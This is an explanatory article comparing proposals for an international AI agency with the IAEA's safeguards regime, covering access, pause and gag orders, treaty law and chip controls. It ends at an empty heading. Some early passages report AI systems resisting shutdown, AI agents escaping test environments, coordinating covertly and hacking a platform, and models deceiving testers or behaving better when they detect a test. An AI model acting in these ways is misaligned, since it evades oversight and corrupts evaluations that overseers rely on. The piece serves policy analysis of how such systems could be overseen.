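# Could an international AI agency issue binding orders to private AI developers? A comparison with the IAEA and other transnational regulators

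## What would an international AI agency want to order, and does one exist?

An international AI agency is a proposed body that states would create by treaty to set rules for advanced artificial intelligence and check whether the companies building it comply. No such agency exists as of December 2026. Supporters usually model it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna organisation whose inspectors verify that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, made that comparison when he proposed an AI body in September 2026, Anews reported. But private companies train the most capable AI models, whereas nuclear weapons programmes belong to governments, so the agency's value would depend heavily on whether it, or a government acting for it, could make an unwilling company obey.

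Much of the demand for an agency comes from doubts about whether AI systems will pursue the aims their developers and users intend, a property called alignment. According to Rudaw, a United Nations panel of 40 scientists and other experts found in July 2026 that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that some systems had resisted human attempts to shut them down. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) recounts that in the same month a swarm of AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked the open-source platform Hugging Face. Outsiders mostly learn of such episodes when the company or the victim chooses to disclose them.

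### Access, pause and silence

An agency worried about this kind of behaviour would want to inspect a developer (a private company that trains advanced AI models), stop its work if necessary, and sometimes keep the matter confidential. Each of these would require a binding order, which is a decision addressed to a named party that must legally obey it or face a penalty.

An *access order* would oblige the developer to admit inspectors, hand over documents, data or model weights, or make staff available for interview. Inspectors would probably start with the evaluation records, which are the results of the developer's tests on a model before release. These could show whether the model tried to switch off its monitoring or lied to its testers, how often, and which unflattering results the company left out of its public account. But tests measure behaviour, and a model that can tell a test from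 real use may behave better in the test. Le Poidevin reported for Reuters that Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, spoke in July of growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI. If he is right, good test results are weaker evidence than they look, and inspectors have reason to examine more than those results.

Training logs are dated records of the computing power and data engineers used to make a model, the behaviour they rewarded, and the points at which they intervened. An inspector could use them to establish whether a training run had passed an agreed size limit. Final test scores look the same whether engineers removed the cause of a bad behaviour or trained the model until the test no longer detected it, but the logs may show which happened.

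Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever holds them can run it. With access to the weights, inspectors could run tests the developer had never seen, study the model's internal computations, and check that the copy they examined matches the one customers use. But weights are also the most valuable thing the company owns, and a thief needs to copy them only once. Interviews carry less risk of theft and would reveal things nobody wrote down, such as a near miss, a test a manager dropped, or an overruled objection. Employees will say less with their employer's lawyer in the room, so a right to interview them is of little use without some protection for them.

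A *pause order* would require the developer to stop training, deploying or offering a model. An agency would want this power because inspection takes weeks, during which a model in training can gain abilities, and because nobody can recall a model's weights once a company has published them. Stopping a training run is technically easy to undo, since developers can resume from the last saved copy. It is still expensive because the chips sit idle. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, along with Elon Musk, called for slower development, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg favoured pressing ahead, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. With the industry divided, a company that paused alone would mostly hand its lead to rivals, which is the main argument for a binding order rather than a voluntary promise.

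An agency might order a pause while it investigates a suspected danger, or as a remedy after it has found one. The legal requirements for the two differ considerably. A company that loses months of work because of a suspicion has a much stronger claim to a quick hearing, and perhaps to compensation, than one whose work was found to be dangerous.

A *gag order* would forbid the developer to disclose an inspection, an investigation or a technical finding. An agency investigating several companies at once would not want the first to warn the rest. It might also find a way to defeat one model's safeguards that works on other companies' models too, and want it kept secret until they have fixed the problem. The inspectors' test questions are also sensitive, because published questions end up in training data and models can then answer them from memory. Of the three orders, this one has the least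 political support. In 2026 governments and companies signed declarations in favour of more disclosure, and a gag order would hide the very incidents that the signatories want reported.

### A developer in California

Suppose a company with its offices, engineers and computers in California is training a new model. An international AI agency based in another country has reason to think the model may be escaping its developer's control. The agency wants the company to pause the training run, give inspectors access to the model's weights and test records, and keep all of this secret. The company declines. It considers the run safe and the weights a trade secret, and it points out that it has broken no American law.

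Whether the company can get away with this depends first on what the United States has agreed to. A treaty is an agreement between states. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that codifies most treaty law, a treaty in force binds its parties (Article 26) but creates no obligations for a state that has not consented (Article 34). If the United States has not joined the AI treaty, the agency's decision has no legal effect in California. If it has joined, the United States owes the agency whatever the treaty promises and cannot use its own law as an excuse for not complying (Article 27). Even then, the company ordinarily owes the agency nothing directly, because it is not a party to the treaty.

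The agency would also have to show that its members gave it the power it claims, because an international organisation, unlike a state, has only the powers its members conferred on it. In 1996 the International Court of Justice declined, by eleven votes to three, to answer the World Health Organization's question about whether a state's use of nuclear weapons would be lawful, because the WHO's functions covered the health effects of such weapons but not their legality. Some powers can be implied, however. In 1949 the same court let the United Nations claim compensation for the killing of its mediator in Palestine, Count Folke Bernadotte, although the UN Charter does not mention such claims, because the UN could not do its work without that power. An AI agency with a mandate to "verify" could perhaps argue by the same reasoning for a right to question staff, but a right to halt a training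 run would be much harder to infer from that mandate.

A state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without a rule that permits it, which in practice means consent. The Permanent Court of International Justice set out this limit in 1927 in the classic *Lotus* case. A French steamer had collided with a Turkish one on the high seas, killing eight Turkish nationals, and Turkey prosecuted a French officer when the ship reached Constantinople. The Court found no breach of international law, since a state may apply its law to some events outside its borders. A foreign government might therefore pass a law about training runs in California and fine the company's branch in its own territory, but its police could not enter the California data centre without US consent. International inspectors also need consent, which a state usually gives in advance in the treaty and can attach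 conditions to.

An order could reach a company by two routes. On the *indirect route*, the agency binds the state, and the state compels the company under its own law. For example, the agency would notify Washington, and an American official with statutory authority would order the company to stop. On the *direct route*, the agency's decision binds the company itself, without a new national decision. The direct route is faster and leaves less room for a government to protect a favoured company, but it is rare, and a state must still enforce the order if the company ignores it.

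The indirect route works only if the government has the necessary legal powers. Many states therefore pass an *implementing law*, a national statute that gives a treaty obligation force against people and companies. Britain needs one whenever a treaty would change private rights, because ministers can ratify a treaty but only Parliament can change domestic law. In the Netherlands, Article 93 of the constitution makes treaty provisions binding once they are published, if their content can bind everyone. A treaty that national courts apply without an implementing law is *self-executing*.

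American law falls between the two. Article VI of the US Constitution makes treaties part of the supreme law of the land, but American courts have long distinguished treaties that take effect on their own from treaties that promise future legislation. In *Foster v. Neilson* (1829), the Supreme Court rejected a land claim under a treaty with Spain because the text said that Spanish grants "shall be ratified and confirmed", which Chief Justice John Marshall read as a promise that Congress would act. Four years later, in *United States v. Percheman*, Marshall looked at the Spanish version, found that it confirmed the grants outright, and changed his mind. A treaty's wording can therefore determine whether it needs legislation, within limits. American lawyers widely accept that a treaty cannot create a crime by itself, so Congress would almost certainly have to pass a law to make refusing the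 agency's inspectors an offence in California.

A government also needs an office that can use such a law. A former chief of staff at the OECD writes in IPS Journal that only a few countries have an AI ministry, and none of those ministries can investigate or sanction companies' market behaviour. The European Commission, which has enforcement powers over AI developers under EU law, is the main exception.

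### The politics in December 2026

The United Nations has two new bodies devoted to AI, both created by General Assembly resolution 79/325 in 2025, and neither has any power over companies. The first is the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, whose findings on control appear above. Its *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes its mandate as policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive, so the panel assesses evidence and does not tell even governments what to do. The second is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments, industry and civil society, which met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Its next session is scheduled for 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026).

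Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's agency for telecoms standards, told a Geneva audience in July that binding global frameworks for AI are essentially unachievable in the current political climate (Stokel-Walker, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, 2026). The record on military AI gives his view some support. States began discussing autonomous weapons under a UN arms-control convention in 2014, and Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* describes a recent setback in the effort to turn those talks into a binding treaty.

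The largest obstacle is the United States, home of the developer in the example and of most of its real counterparts. On 20 February 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, told a summit in New Delhi that "we totally reject global governance of AI." *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) also argues that AI governance must be local and warns against centralised control. Brookings's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* notes that the United States nonetheless signed the summit's closing declaration. This suggests that Washington objects more to international authority than to international statements. Kratsios took the same line on 23 September at the UN Security Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Article 25 of the UN Charter requires members to carry out the Council's decisions,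 but the meeting was only a briefing, and the United States can veto any decision that might follow.

Two days before that meeting, Norway and Finland published the closest thing to an official proposal for an agency, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). In it, 22 leaders representing 20 states and the European Commission ask UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. Verification would need something like an access order. But the leaders propose responding to a dangerous model with a meeting of governments, and do not mention a power to pause anyone's work. They also ask for mandatory testing before release, but do not say who would impose it. Neither the United States nor China had signed the call at its launch. Some academics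 have drafted treaties that go considerably further, but no government has adopted one.

On 29 September six AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). The one-page text describes internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a supervising committee of the board. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* notes that the accord is not legally enforceable. A former official of the US committee that screens foreign investment wrote in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that a government lawyer would strike the phrase "we believe each company should implement" from a real agreement. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers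 of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, at a White House meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Such an auditor may see much of what an agency's inspectors would want to see, but the company can dismiss an auditor it hires.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November, with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral among its signatories. Developers promised to let qualified independent experts evaluate their models and to build mechanisms for interrupting those models, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). Such mechanisms would make a pause order easier to carry out, but the promise gives no outside body the right to demand their use. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the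 French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacks teeth.

On 23 November, at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, backed by independent, credible oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). According to Mediafax, the organisers wanted common principles that each country could adapt to its own system, rather than a treaty or binding rules. This approach would leave any power over developers with national governments. Guterres leaves office at the end of December and has said he will urge his successor to give particular attention to the control of AI.

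## What powers do the published proposals give such an agency?

A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, comes closer than any other proposal to letting an international AI agency command a company. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles with a commentary on each. It aims to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which Article II defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, until researchers know how to make it safe. Scher and colleagues think this could take decades. They call the text illustrative, leave many technical details to unwritten annexes, and concede that governments lack the will to adopt it. Unlike most other proposals, however, its articles are specific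 enough to apply to the developer in California.

### The MIRI draft's council and size limits

Article III creates a Coalition Technical Body, led by a Director-General, to set the detailed rules and coordinate inspections. It answers to an Executive Council whose only initial members are the United States and China. The Council decides by consensus, appoints the Director-General for four years, and can recall them. Each Council member can veto any decision of the technical body.

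If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General may immediately change the limits on training size, the size of chip cluster that falls under the treaty, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. The draft is unclear about whether a Council member can veto the change during those thirty days. The general veto covers every decision of the technical body, which suggests that a member can, but an emergency power would be of little use if the United States or China could cancel it immediately. A new limit is a rule for everyone rather than an order to a named company, but it can have the same effect. If the Director-General lowers the training limit below the size of a run already under way, that run immediately becomes unlawful.

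The limits are measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, and the total used in training is a rough guide to how capable the model will be. Under Article IV, developers may train models with less than 10²² FLOP (ten thousand billion billion) without approval. They need approval between 10²² and 10²⁴, and the draft bans training above 10²⁴. A lower ceiling of 10²³ applies to further training of existing models. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, running at half their peak speed in a low-precision number format, together perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would reach 10²² in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years.

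The ceiling is below the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues describe as near the state of the art in August 2025. If the California developer is training a leading model, its run would be illegal from the day the treaty took effect, and the United States would have to stop it even if no one had seen the model misbehave. The agency's power to pause a run therefore matters only for smaller models and for larger ones that the technical body exempts, such as medical systems.

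### Who has to obey the pause order?

Before a run in the middle band can start, the developer's government must report it to the technical body, with all the training code and data. Inspectors representing the United States and China must then approve it in writing, on site. Either side can refuse or demand changes. Inspectors may refuse if they lack access to the data, and they must check that the code uses only approved techniques, but the draft does not limit them to those grounds or set a deadline. A Chinese official could therefore block a private training run in California by not signing. Once the run is under way, the government must supply saved copies of the model's weights on request, including the final version.

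If monitoring then reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", Article IV(2)(e) lets the technical body order a pause until it considers the run safe to continue. The sentence does not specify who must obey. Read alone, it could directly bind whoever operates the computers, but under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty's words take their ordinary meaning in context, and the context here suggests that the order binds governments. Article IV opens with a promise by "each Party", meaning each state that has joined, not to permit oversized runs by any entity within its jurisdiction. Each Party must also report runs, supply copies of models, and halt any unlawful run it discovers.

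The technical body would therefore most likely send its pause order to the US government, which would need an American law to pass it on to developers. That seems to be the assumption in the commentary, which cites two precedents. Congress passed a statute in 1998 to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention to American companies, and it amended the Clean Air Act after the United States ratified the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances.

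The draft contains little about what happens if the developer refuses. Article IX requires each state to create penalties strong enough to deter forbidden research, but no similar clause covers forbidden training or a company that ignores a pause order. A government that has promised to prevent forbidden training runs would presumably have to punish them, but it could set a fine too low to deter a large company.

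The developer also could not appeal. The draft treaty provides no tribunal, no right to a hearing and no duty to give reasons. The developer's best hope would be to persuade the US government to use its veto. A French or Emirati company would not have that option, because its government has no seat on the Council. Companies in the two countries whose AI the treaty most needs to restrain would therefore have the strongest protection against the agency's mistakes.

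### Control of the chips

Much of the draft concerns hardware, because officials can find and count chips more easily than they can judge what a company is computing. Article V requires each government to locate every cluster more powerful than sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days, the government must bring these clusters into facilities it has declared to the technical body and send the body a register of the chips' locations and serial numbers, which it must update every 90 days. After that, nobody may move AI chips without the technical body's approval.

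Private owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into someone else's building. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could use eminent domain, its power to take private property for public use. The Fifth Amendment would then require it to pay compensation.

Under Article VII, declared facilities accept continuous verification of how they use their chips. The methods include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of electricity use, and rerunning a sample of computations to check that the operator described them honestly. The commentary cites two American precedents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant, and slaughterhouses cannot operate unless federal meat inspectors are present. These precedents show that a government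 can supervise private businesses constantly. They are weaker evidence that a company would have to tolerate foreign inspectors, because the inspectors in both cases are American officials acting under American statutes.

Article VII also goes beyond inspection. If the technical body cannot be sure what some chips are doing, the hardware "must be powered off", though the text again does not specify who must do it. The draft also allows for devices on the chips that would let the Executive Council disable them remotely if it could not verify compliance. This would largely remove the need for a binding order, because the agency could switch off the chips without relying on the developer to obey or on a court to compel it. A developer that objected would have to go to court after its run had stopped. However, the United States and China would both have to agree to use the switch, and the commentary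 estimates that mechanisms that could resist tampering by a capable government are two to five years away.

### Research, interviews and inspections

Article VIII restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with the design of better AI chips. States must prevent any entity within their jurisdiction from doing work the agency bans outright, and must not fund, teach or publish it themselves. (Whether a government could lawfully forbid a company to publish is a separate constitutional question.) A researcher or company may ask the technical body what the restrictions cover, or ask it to change them. Apart from whistleblowing, this is the only way the draft clearly allows a private party to approach the agency in its own name, and it includes no right to have an unfavourable answer reviewed.

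Article IX proposes that American and Chinese officials interview people who used to do forbidden research, to check that nobody is doing it secretly. Each researcher's own government could observe the interview. The article also suggests placing auditors inside high-risk organisations. But it does not oblige researchers to answer questions, so an access order covering staff would again depend on national law.

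The whistleblower provisions in Article X are firmer. States must protect people who report violations and offer them asylum, and any contract purporting to stop them from reporting is "void and unenforceable". Most of the draft promises future action by governments, but the clause on contracts states a legal result. An American court might therefore treat it as self-executing, for much the same reason that Marshall changed his mind about the Spanish land grants.

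Article X also provides for challenge inspections of sites where someone suspects a violation. Any member state can request one. If the Executive Council agrees, the host country must grant access within 24 hours, which is extremely fast by diplomatic standards. In the meantime, foreign officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site. Each country can face at most twenty such inspections a year. The treaty is written for governments that distrust each other, but the Council decides by consensus, so the United States and China, the two main suspects, could each veto an inspection on their own territory. The other country could still learn something from a refusal, and both would keep their own spies and satellites.

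The draft's provisions on trade secrets are hard to reconcile. Article X requires the technical body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China, but Article XIII provides that governments will not gain access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees. A California developer that surrendered its model weights could not tell from the text whether China would receive them.

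### Disputes and force

Only states can bring a dispute under Article XI. The accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. The Council can then demand extra monitoring, require the state to give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions. If the Council's usual consensus rule applies, a finding against the United States or China would need that country's own agreement.

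Under Article XII, states could enforce the treaty against a company directly, without going through its government. A state may take "Protective Actions" against "a State or other actor" that is trying to build superintelligence, inside or outside the treaty. Except in emergencies, it must first try milder measures, such as sanctions. After that it may sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb data centres, provided the action is necessary and proportionate. It does not need to ask the Council beforehand, because the Council reviews the action only once it has begun. Under Article II, anyone who trains above the limits without authorisation is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence, so an attacking state would not have to prove intent.

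The draft treaty's legal basis for military strikes is weak. It relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Some governments interpret this broadly to include imminent attacks, but a training run is neither. The treaty's members could promise not to retaliate against one another, but they could not give up the rights of non-members, and under Article 103 their obligations under the Charter would prevail over the treaty if the two conflicted. Missile strikes would also do little to help an agency obtain a company's test records.

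### Three looser designs

Other proposals would require less of states and are less detailed. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed earlier plans and found that they disagree widely about when oversight should begin. One draft treaty sets the threshold at 10²¹ FLOP, while the campaign group PauseAI sets it at 10²⁵, ten thousand times higher. They propose a "conditional" treaty under which a model above some threshold could go ahead only if it passed scrutiny by the AI safety institutes, the government bodies that several countries have set up to test advanced models.

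The paper's abstract gives this network of institutes "authority to pause development if risks are unacceptable", but the detailed recommendations give it less power. The institutes judge the risk, and member states "should ensure" that development stops. This is the indirect route, in which the institutes make a finding and a government issues the order. The proposal does not specify whether one institute's finding would be enough, how quickly a government must act on it, or whether the developer could contest it.

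The developer would carry the burden of convincing the institutes that the risk is acceptable. That standard is demanding, because the British institute itself has stated that today's tests cannot certify a model as safe. An institute that took the standard literally might never approve anything. Scholefield and colleagues also note that an institute may get deep access only to models from its own country, in which case American officials would examine the California developer. The company would find them easier to accept than foreign inspectors, but other governments would have reason to wonder how rigorously they were examining one of their country's most valuable firms.

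Several plans in their review would take the most advanced work away from companies, which avoids the problem of giving them orders about it. In a draft treaty by Tolga Bilge, for example, only a joint international laboratory could train models above 10²³ FLOP, and nobody could exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵. An agency with its own laboratory can pause work there by telling its staff to stop, but governments would still have to keep private firms below the lower limit.

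The idea has a precedent in nuclear policy. *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (Chesterman, 2021) recounts that in 1946 the United States, Britain and Canada proposed an international body with exclusive control of atomic power, from raw materials to power plants, and that the Soviet Union rejected it. The IAEA followed in 1957 as a less ambitious alternative, under which countries would share nuclear technology in exchange for promises not to build bombs with it.

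Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, proposed an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA. It would police a few "red lines", chiefly against autonomous weapons without meaningful human control and AI that nobody can contain. It would also set safety standards, collect information about rogue systems and coordinate the response to emergencies, but it could not order companies to do anything. Chesterman argues that states must do the enforcing because only they have the public authority to do it. He also argues that this weakness in international law is partly deliberate, since stricter rules attract fewer members. The MIRI draft would be a hard test of that claim because its rules are far stricter and it needs nearly every country to join.

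*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024, posted July 2025) proposes an agency that would monitor individual firms and data centres, whereas a rival proposal would certify whole countries. At first the agency would compare what companies publish with what they promised and with what outside testers find. Later it might use cryptographic methods that show whether chips are busy without revealing what they compute. Inspections would come last and, to protect trade secrets, might only check randomly chosen chips for tampering. Belfield points to the 1990s, when the American drug industry lobbied against an inspection system for biological weapons because it feared losing such secrets.

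In this scheme, national regulators keep the power to halt a training run. The agency's leverage comes from a separate agreement, in which the countries that make advanced AI chips would refuse to export them in quantity to any country that fails the agency's checks. That could work well against a country that imports its chips, but it would do little to the United States, which designs most of these chips and leads the existing export controls. The agency would therefore have the most difficulty with the developer in California. Belfield also expects that the agency would probably consist of American allies, without China, so it would have no access to the developer's Chinese rivals.

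### Is the IAEA a good model?

Belfield answers three common objections to an IAEA for AI. One is that governments agreed on the danger of nuclear weapons in 1957 but do not agree about AI. He replies that they already share serious national security concerns and that testing will produce the evidence to settle their remaining disagreements. Events have supported him only in part. Better evidence may be necessary for agreement, but it was not enough for the White House, which rejected global governance of AI two months after the UN panel's findings of July 2026.

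An agency that watches data centres has something physical to inspect, perhaps more so than the IAEA did in its early years. Another objection is that AI, unlike uranium, is software that anyone can copy. This is true of a finished model, but Belfield points out that training one takes enormous amounts of electricity and specialised chips. Many steps in making those chips have only one to three suppliers worldwide, compared with 6 to 59 for each item that nuclear exporters control.

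Controls on hardware weaken over time because AI developers need less of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and would fall below the level at which their draft requires approval. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not fall in this way, because the physics stays the same. The MIRI draft therefore has to restrict research as well as chips, and an agency that copied only the IAEA's inspections would monitor less and less of the danger.

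Critics also argue that the IAEA has failed. India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement whose commitments the agency verifies, and North Korea left the treaty and tested one. Belfield answers that most assessments judge the agency very successful, and most people who follow the subject credit the treaty with keeping the number of nuclear powers low. Four extra nuclear powers in half a century is tolerable if the goal is to slow the spread of a weapon. But MIRI believes a single superintelligence anywhere would be a catastrophe, so its draft requires a state that leaves to give up its large chip clusters, and allows the use of force against it afterward.

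A more serious problem is that under the NPT, the IAEA mainly inspects countries without nuclear weapons. The countries that already had the bomb kept it, and Chesterman notes that even the IAEA's official history calls the agency "essentially irrelevant" to the Cold War arms race. In AI, the companies that an agency would most want to inspect or pause are in the United States and China, the equivalents of the nuclear powers. The IAEA also offers technology in exchange for restraint, which would be of little use to a developer that already has the technology.

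## What can the IAEA require, and from whom?

The IAEA cannot inspect anything until a government signs an agreement letting it in. Article XII of the IAEA's Statute, its 1956 founding treaty, gives the agency broad inspection powers. But these apply only to projects the agency supports and to arrangements whose parties have asked it to apply *safeguards*, its system for verifying that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Joining the agency therefore does not commit a country to admitting inspectors. The country does that in a separate safeguards agreement, which also determines how much of Article XII the inspectors can use.

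### The powers in the Statute

On paper, Article XII.A.6 of the IAEA Statute gives inspectors almost all the powers an access order would need. They have access "at all times to all places and data", and to anyone whose job involves the safeguarded material or equipment, as necessary to account for the material and check compliance. The state may send officials with the inspectors, provided they do not delay them. An AI agency whose statute used the same wording could ask for training logs and staff interviews with little dispute over its mandate.

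Some of the agency's other powers resemble a pause order, or at least a licence. It can examine a reactor's design and withhold approval if the reactor would serve a military purpose or fall short of safety standards. It can require health and safety measures, and it must approve the method of reprocessing used fuel. These powers made sense because the agency's founders expected it to supply nuclear material, and a supplier can set conditions.

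The penalties are also designed for states that receive the agency's help. If a state breaks the rules and does not correct the problem within a reasonable time, the Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, can cut off assistance and call for the return of materials and equipment. The agency's General Conference can suspend the state's membership rights by a two-thirds vote. Neither body can fine anyone or close a plant.

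The more serious consequences come from outside the agency. Under Article XII.C, the Board must report any non-compliance it finds to all members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. The Security Council can then impose sanctions.

### The standard agreement

Most safeguards agreements follow a model the IAEA published in 1972, *The Structure and Content of Agreements between the Agency and States*, usually known as INFCIRC/153. Under paragraph 7, the state sets up a national system to account for its nuclear material, and the agency checks the results with its own measurements. The state must arrange for plants to keep records for at least five years and must report changes in their stocks every month.

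For each area of a plant, the agency compares the books with what is physically there:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

If an area starts the year with 100 kg of uranium, receives 50 kg and ships 40 kg, it should end it with 110 kg. If inspectors measure 108 kg, 2 kg is unaccounted for. Someone may have stolen it, or the scales may be slightly wrong, so paragraph 30 requires the agency to state the limits of accuracy. Large plants are harder to check because a small percentage error can amount to a lot of material. An error of 1% on 800 kg of plutonium is 8 kg, which the agency treats as roughly enough for one bomb.

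Routine inspections cover less than the Statute's "all places" would suggest. Inspectors have access only to records and to "strategic points" agreed with the state in advance. Paragraph 80 caps their time at 50 inspector-days a year for a reactor. For a plant that handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, the cap is at least 450. The agency gives 24 hours' notice at the most sensitive plants and a week elsewhere, although it can make some visits unannounced. Paragraph 87 forbids inspectors to operate equipment or direct the staff, so they could not order a technician to shut down equipment even if they saw something alarming.

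If the agency considers the state's information inadequate, it can seek a *special inspection*, which may include places outside the agreed points. Under paragraph 77, it must consult the state first, and it obtains the extra access "in agreement with the State". A state that disagrees can refer the question to the Board or to arbitration, which could take months.

Paragraph 18 lets the Board avoid the delay. If the Board decides that some action by the state is "essential and urgent" for verification, it can call on the state to act immediately, even while a dispute is pending. This is the nearest thing to a binding order in the IAEA's system, but the Board addresses it to a government and can use it only to verify that nuclear material has not gone into weapons. The Board could not use it to stop a reactor just because the reactor was dangerous. An older model, INFCIRC/66, still governs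 safeguards in India, Israel and Pakistan. Its paragraph 11 requires an explicit Board decision before the agency can even request that a state stop building or running a plant.

Under paragraph 19 of the standard agreement, the Board can report a state to the Security Council if the agency cannot verify that there has been no diversion. The Board does not have to prove that diversion took place, but it must give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. A similar rule could be very useful to an AI agency, because inspectors would seldom be able to prove that a model was misaligned but could often show that the developer had given them too little evidence to rule out misalignment.

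Other disputes about the agreement can go to three arbitrators, whose decision binds both the agency and the state. But paragraph 22 excludes findings under paragraph 19, which a state would most want to contest. The plant's owner has no right to take part in either procedure.

Plant owners benefit from the rules on secrecy. Paragraph 5 of the model agreement requires the agency to protect commercial secrets and largely forbids it to publish what it learns. Under paragraph 8, a state can have inspectors examine especially sensitive designs on its own premises instead of sending copies to Vienna. An AI agency could treat model weights the same way. These duties of secrecy apply only to the agency, so a plant owner may tell a newspaper about an inspection unless its own government forbids it.

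### Short notice and private research

This system failed badly in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors uncovered a large secret weapons programme that annual inspections of Iraq's declared plants had almost entirely missed (Kerr and Nikitin, 2017). Most of the declared material had been where Iraq recorded it, but the weapons work went on elsewhere.

The agency responded in 1997 with the Model Additional Protocol, or INFCIRC/540, which states can choose to add to their safeguards agreements. By October 2017, 148 countries had signed an additional protocol. The model text, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), requires a state to declare more, including uranium mines, the manufacture of certain equipment and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can then look for activities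 the state has left out.

Article 4 of the Protocol gives the state at least 24 hours' notice. Inspectors who are already on a site and want to see another building there need to give only two hours' notice, or less in exceptional cases. They must put their reasons in writing. If a question has arisen about the state's declaration, they must let the state explain before they ask for access, unless the delay would defeat the purpose. At the site they can look around, measure radiation and take dust samples, in which a few particles may reveal enrichment from years earlier. Neither the Protocol nor INFCIRC/153 lists interviews among the inspectors' activities, so the Statute's broad access to people has no clear counterpart in the agreements that states sign.

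Article 7 allows *managed access*, which is inspection under agreed limits, such as covering a piece of equipment or keeping inspectors out of one room. A state can request it to protect commercially sensitive information, but the limits must still let inspectors give credible assurance that nobody is hiding nuclear work at the location.

The Protocol is weaker on private research. Under Article 2.a, a state "shall" declare nuclear research that it funds, authorises or controls. For sensitive research that private companies do on their own, such as work on enrichment, Article 2.b asks the state only to make "every reasonable effort". Article 5.b similarly allows a state that is unable to let inspectors into a research site to make every reasonable effort to satisfy them by other means. The drafters presumably knew that some governments could not easily order a private laboratory to admit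 inspectors. This gap is modest in the nuclear industry because governments fund or license most of the important work, but an AI treaty that copied the clause would be weakest on private research, where strong rules would matter most.

### How does an order reach a private plant?

Suppose the IAEA wants to visit a privately owned reactor in Japan. It notifies the Japanese government, which has already approved the inspectors by name and issued their visas. Japanese officials can accompany them, and the agency later reports its results to the government. If the company refuses them entry, it breaks Japanese law, but only Japan is in breach of the safeguards agreement.

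INFCIRC/153 consistently places obligations on the state rather than the plant operator. Paragraph 9 makes the state responsible for ensuring that inspectors can do their job. Inspectors who want the plant's staff to carry out an operation may ask the operator directly, but they cannot order it. Under paragraph 15, the agency reimburses "extraordinary expenses" that a person under the state's jurisdiction incurs because of a specific request only if it agreed to do so beforehand. Under such a rule, a developer whose chips sat idle during an inspection would have no right to compensation unless someone had negotiated it in advance.

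The IAEA therefore reaches companies indirectly, through national law, and its power over a company is only as strong as that law. The United States has its own statutes for admitting inspectors. In the European Union, Euratom, the nuclear body its member states created in 1957, can also address operators directly.

### Inspection by invitation in the United States and China

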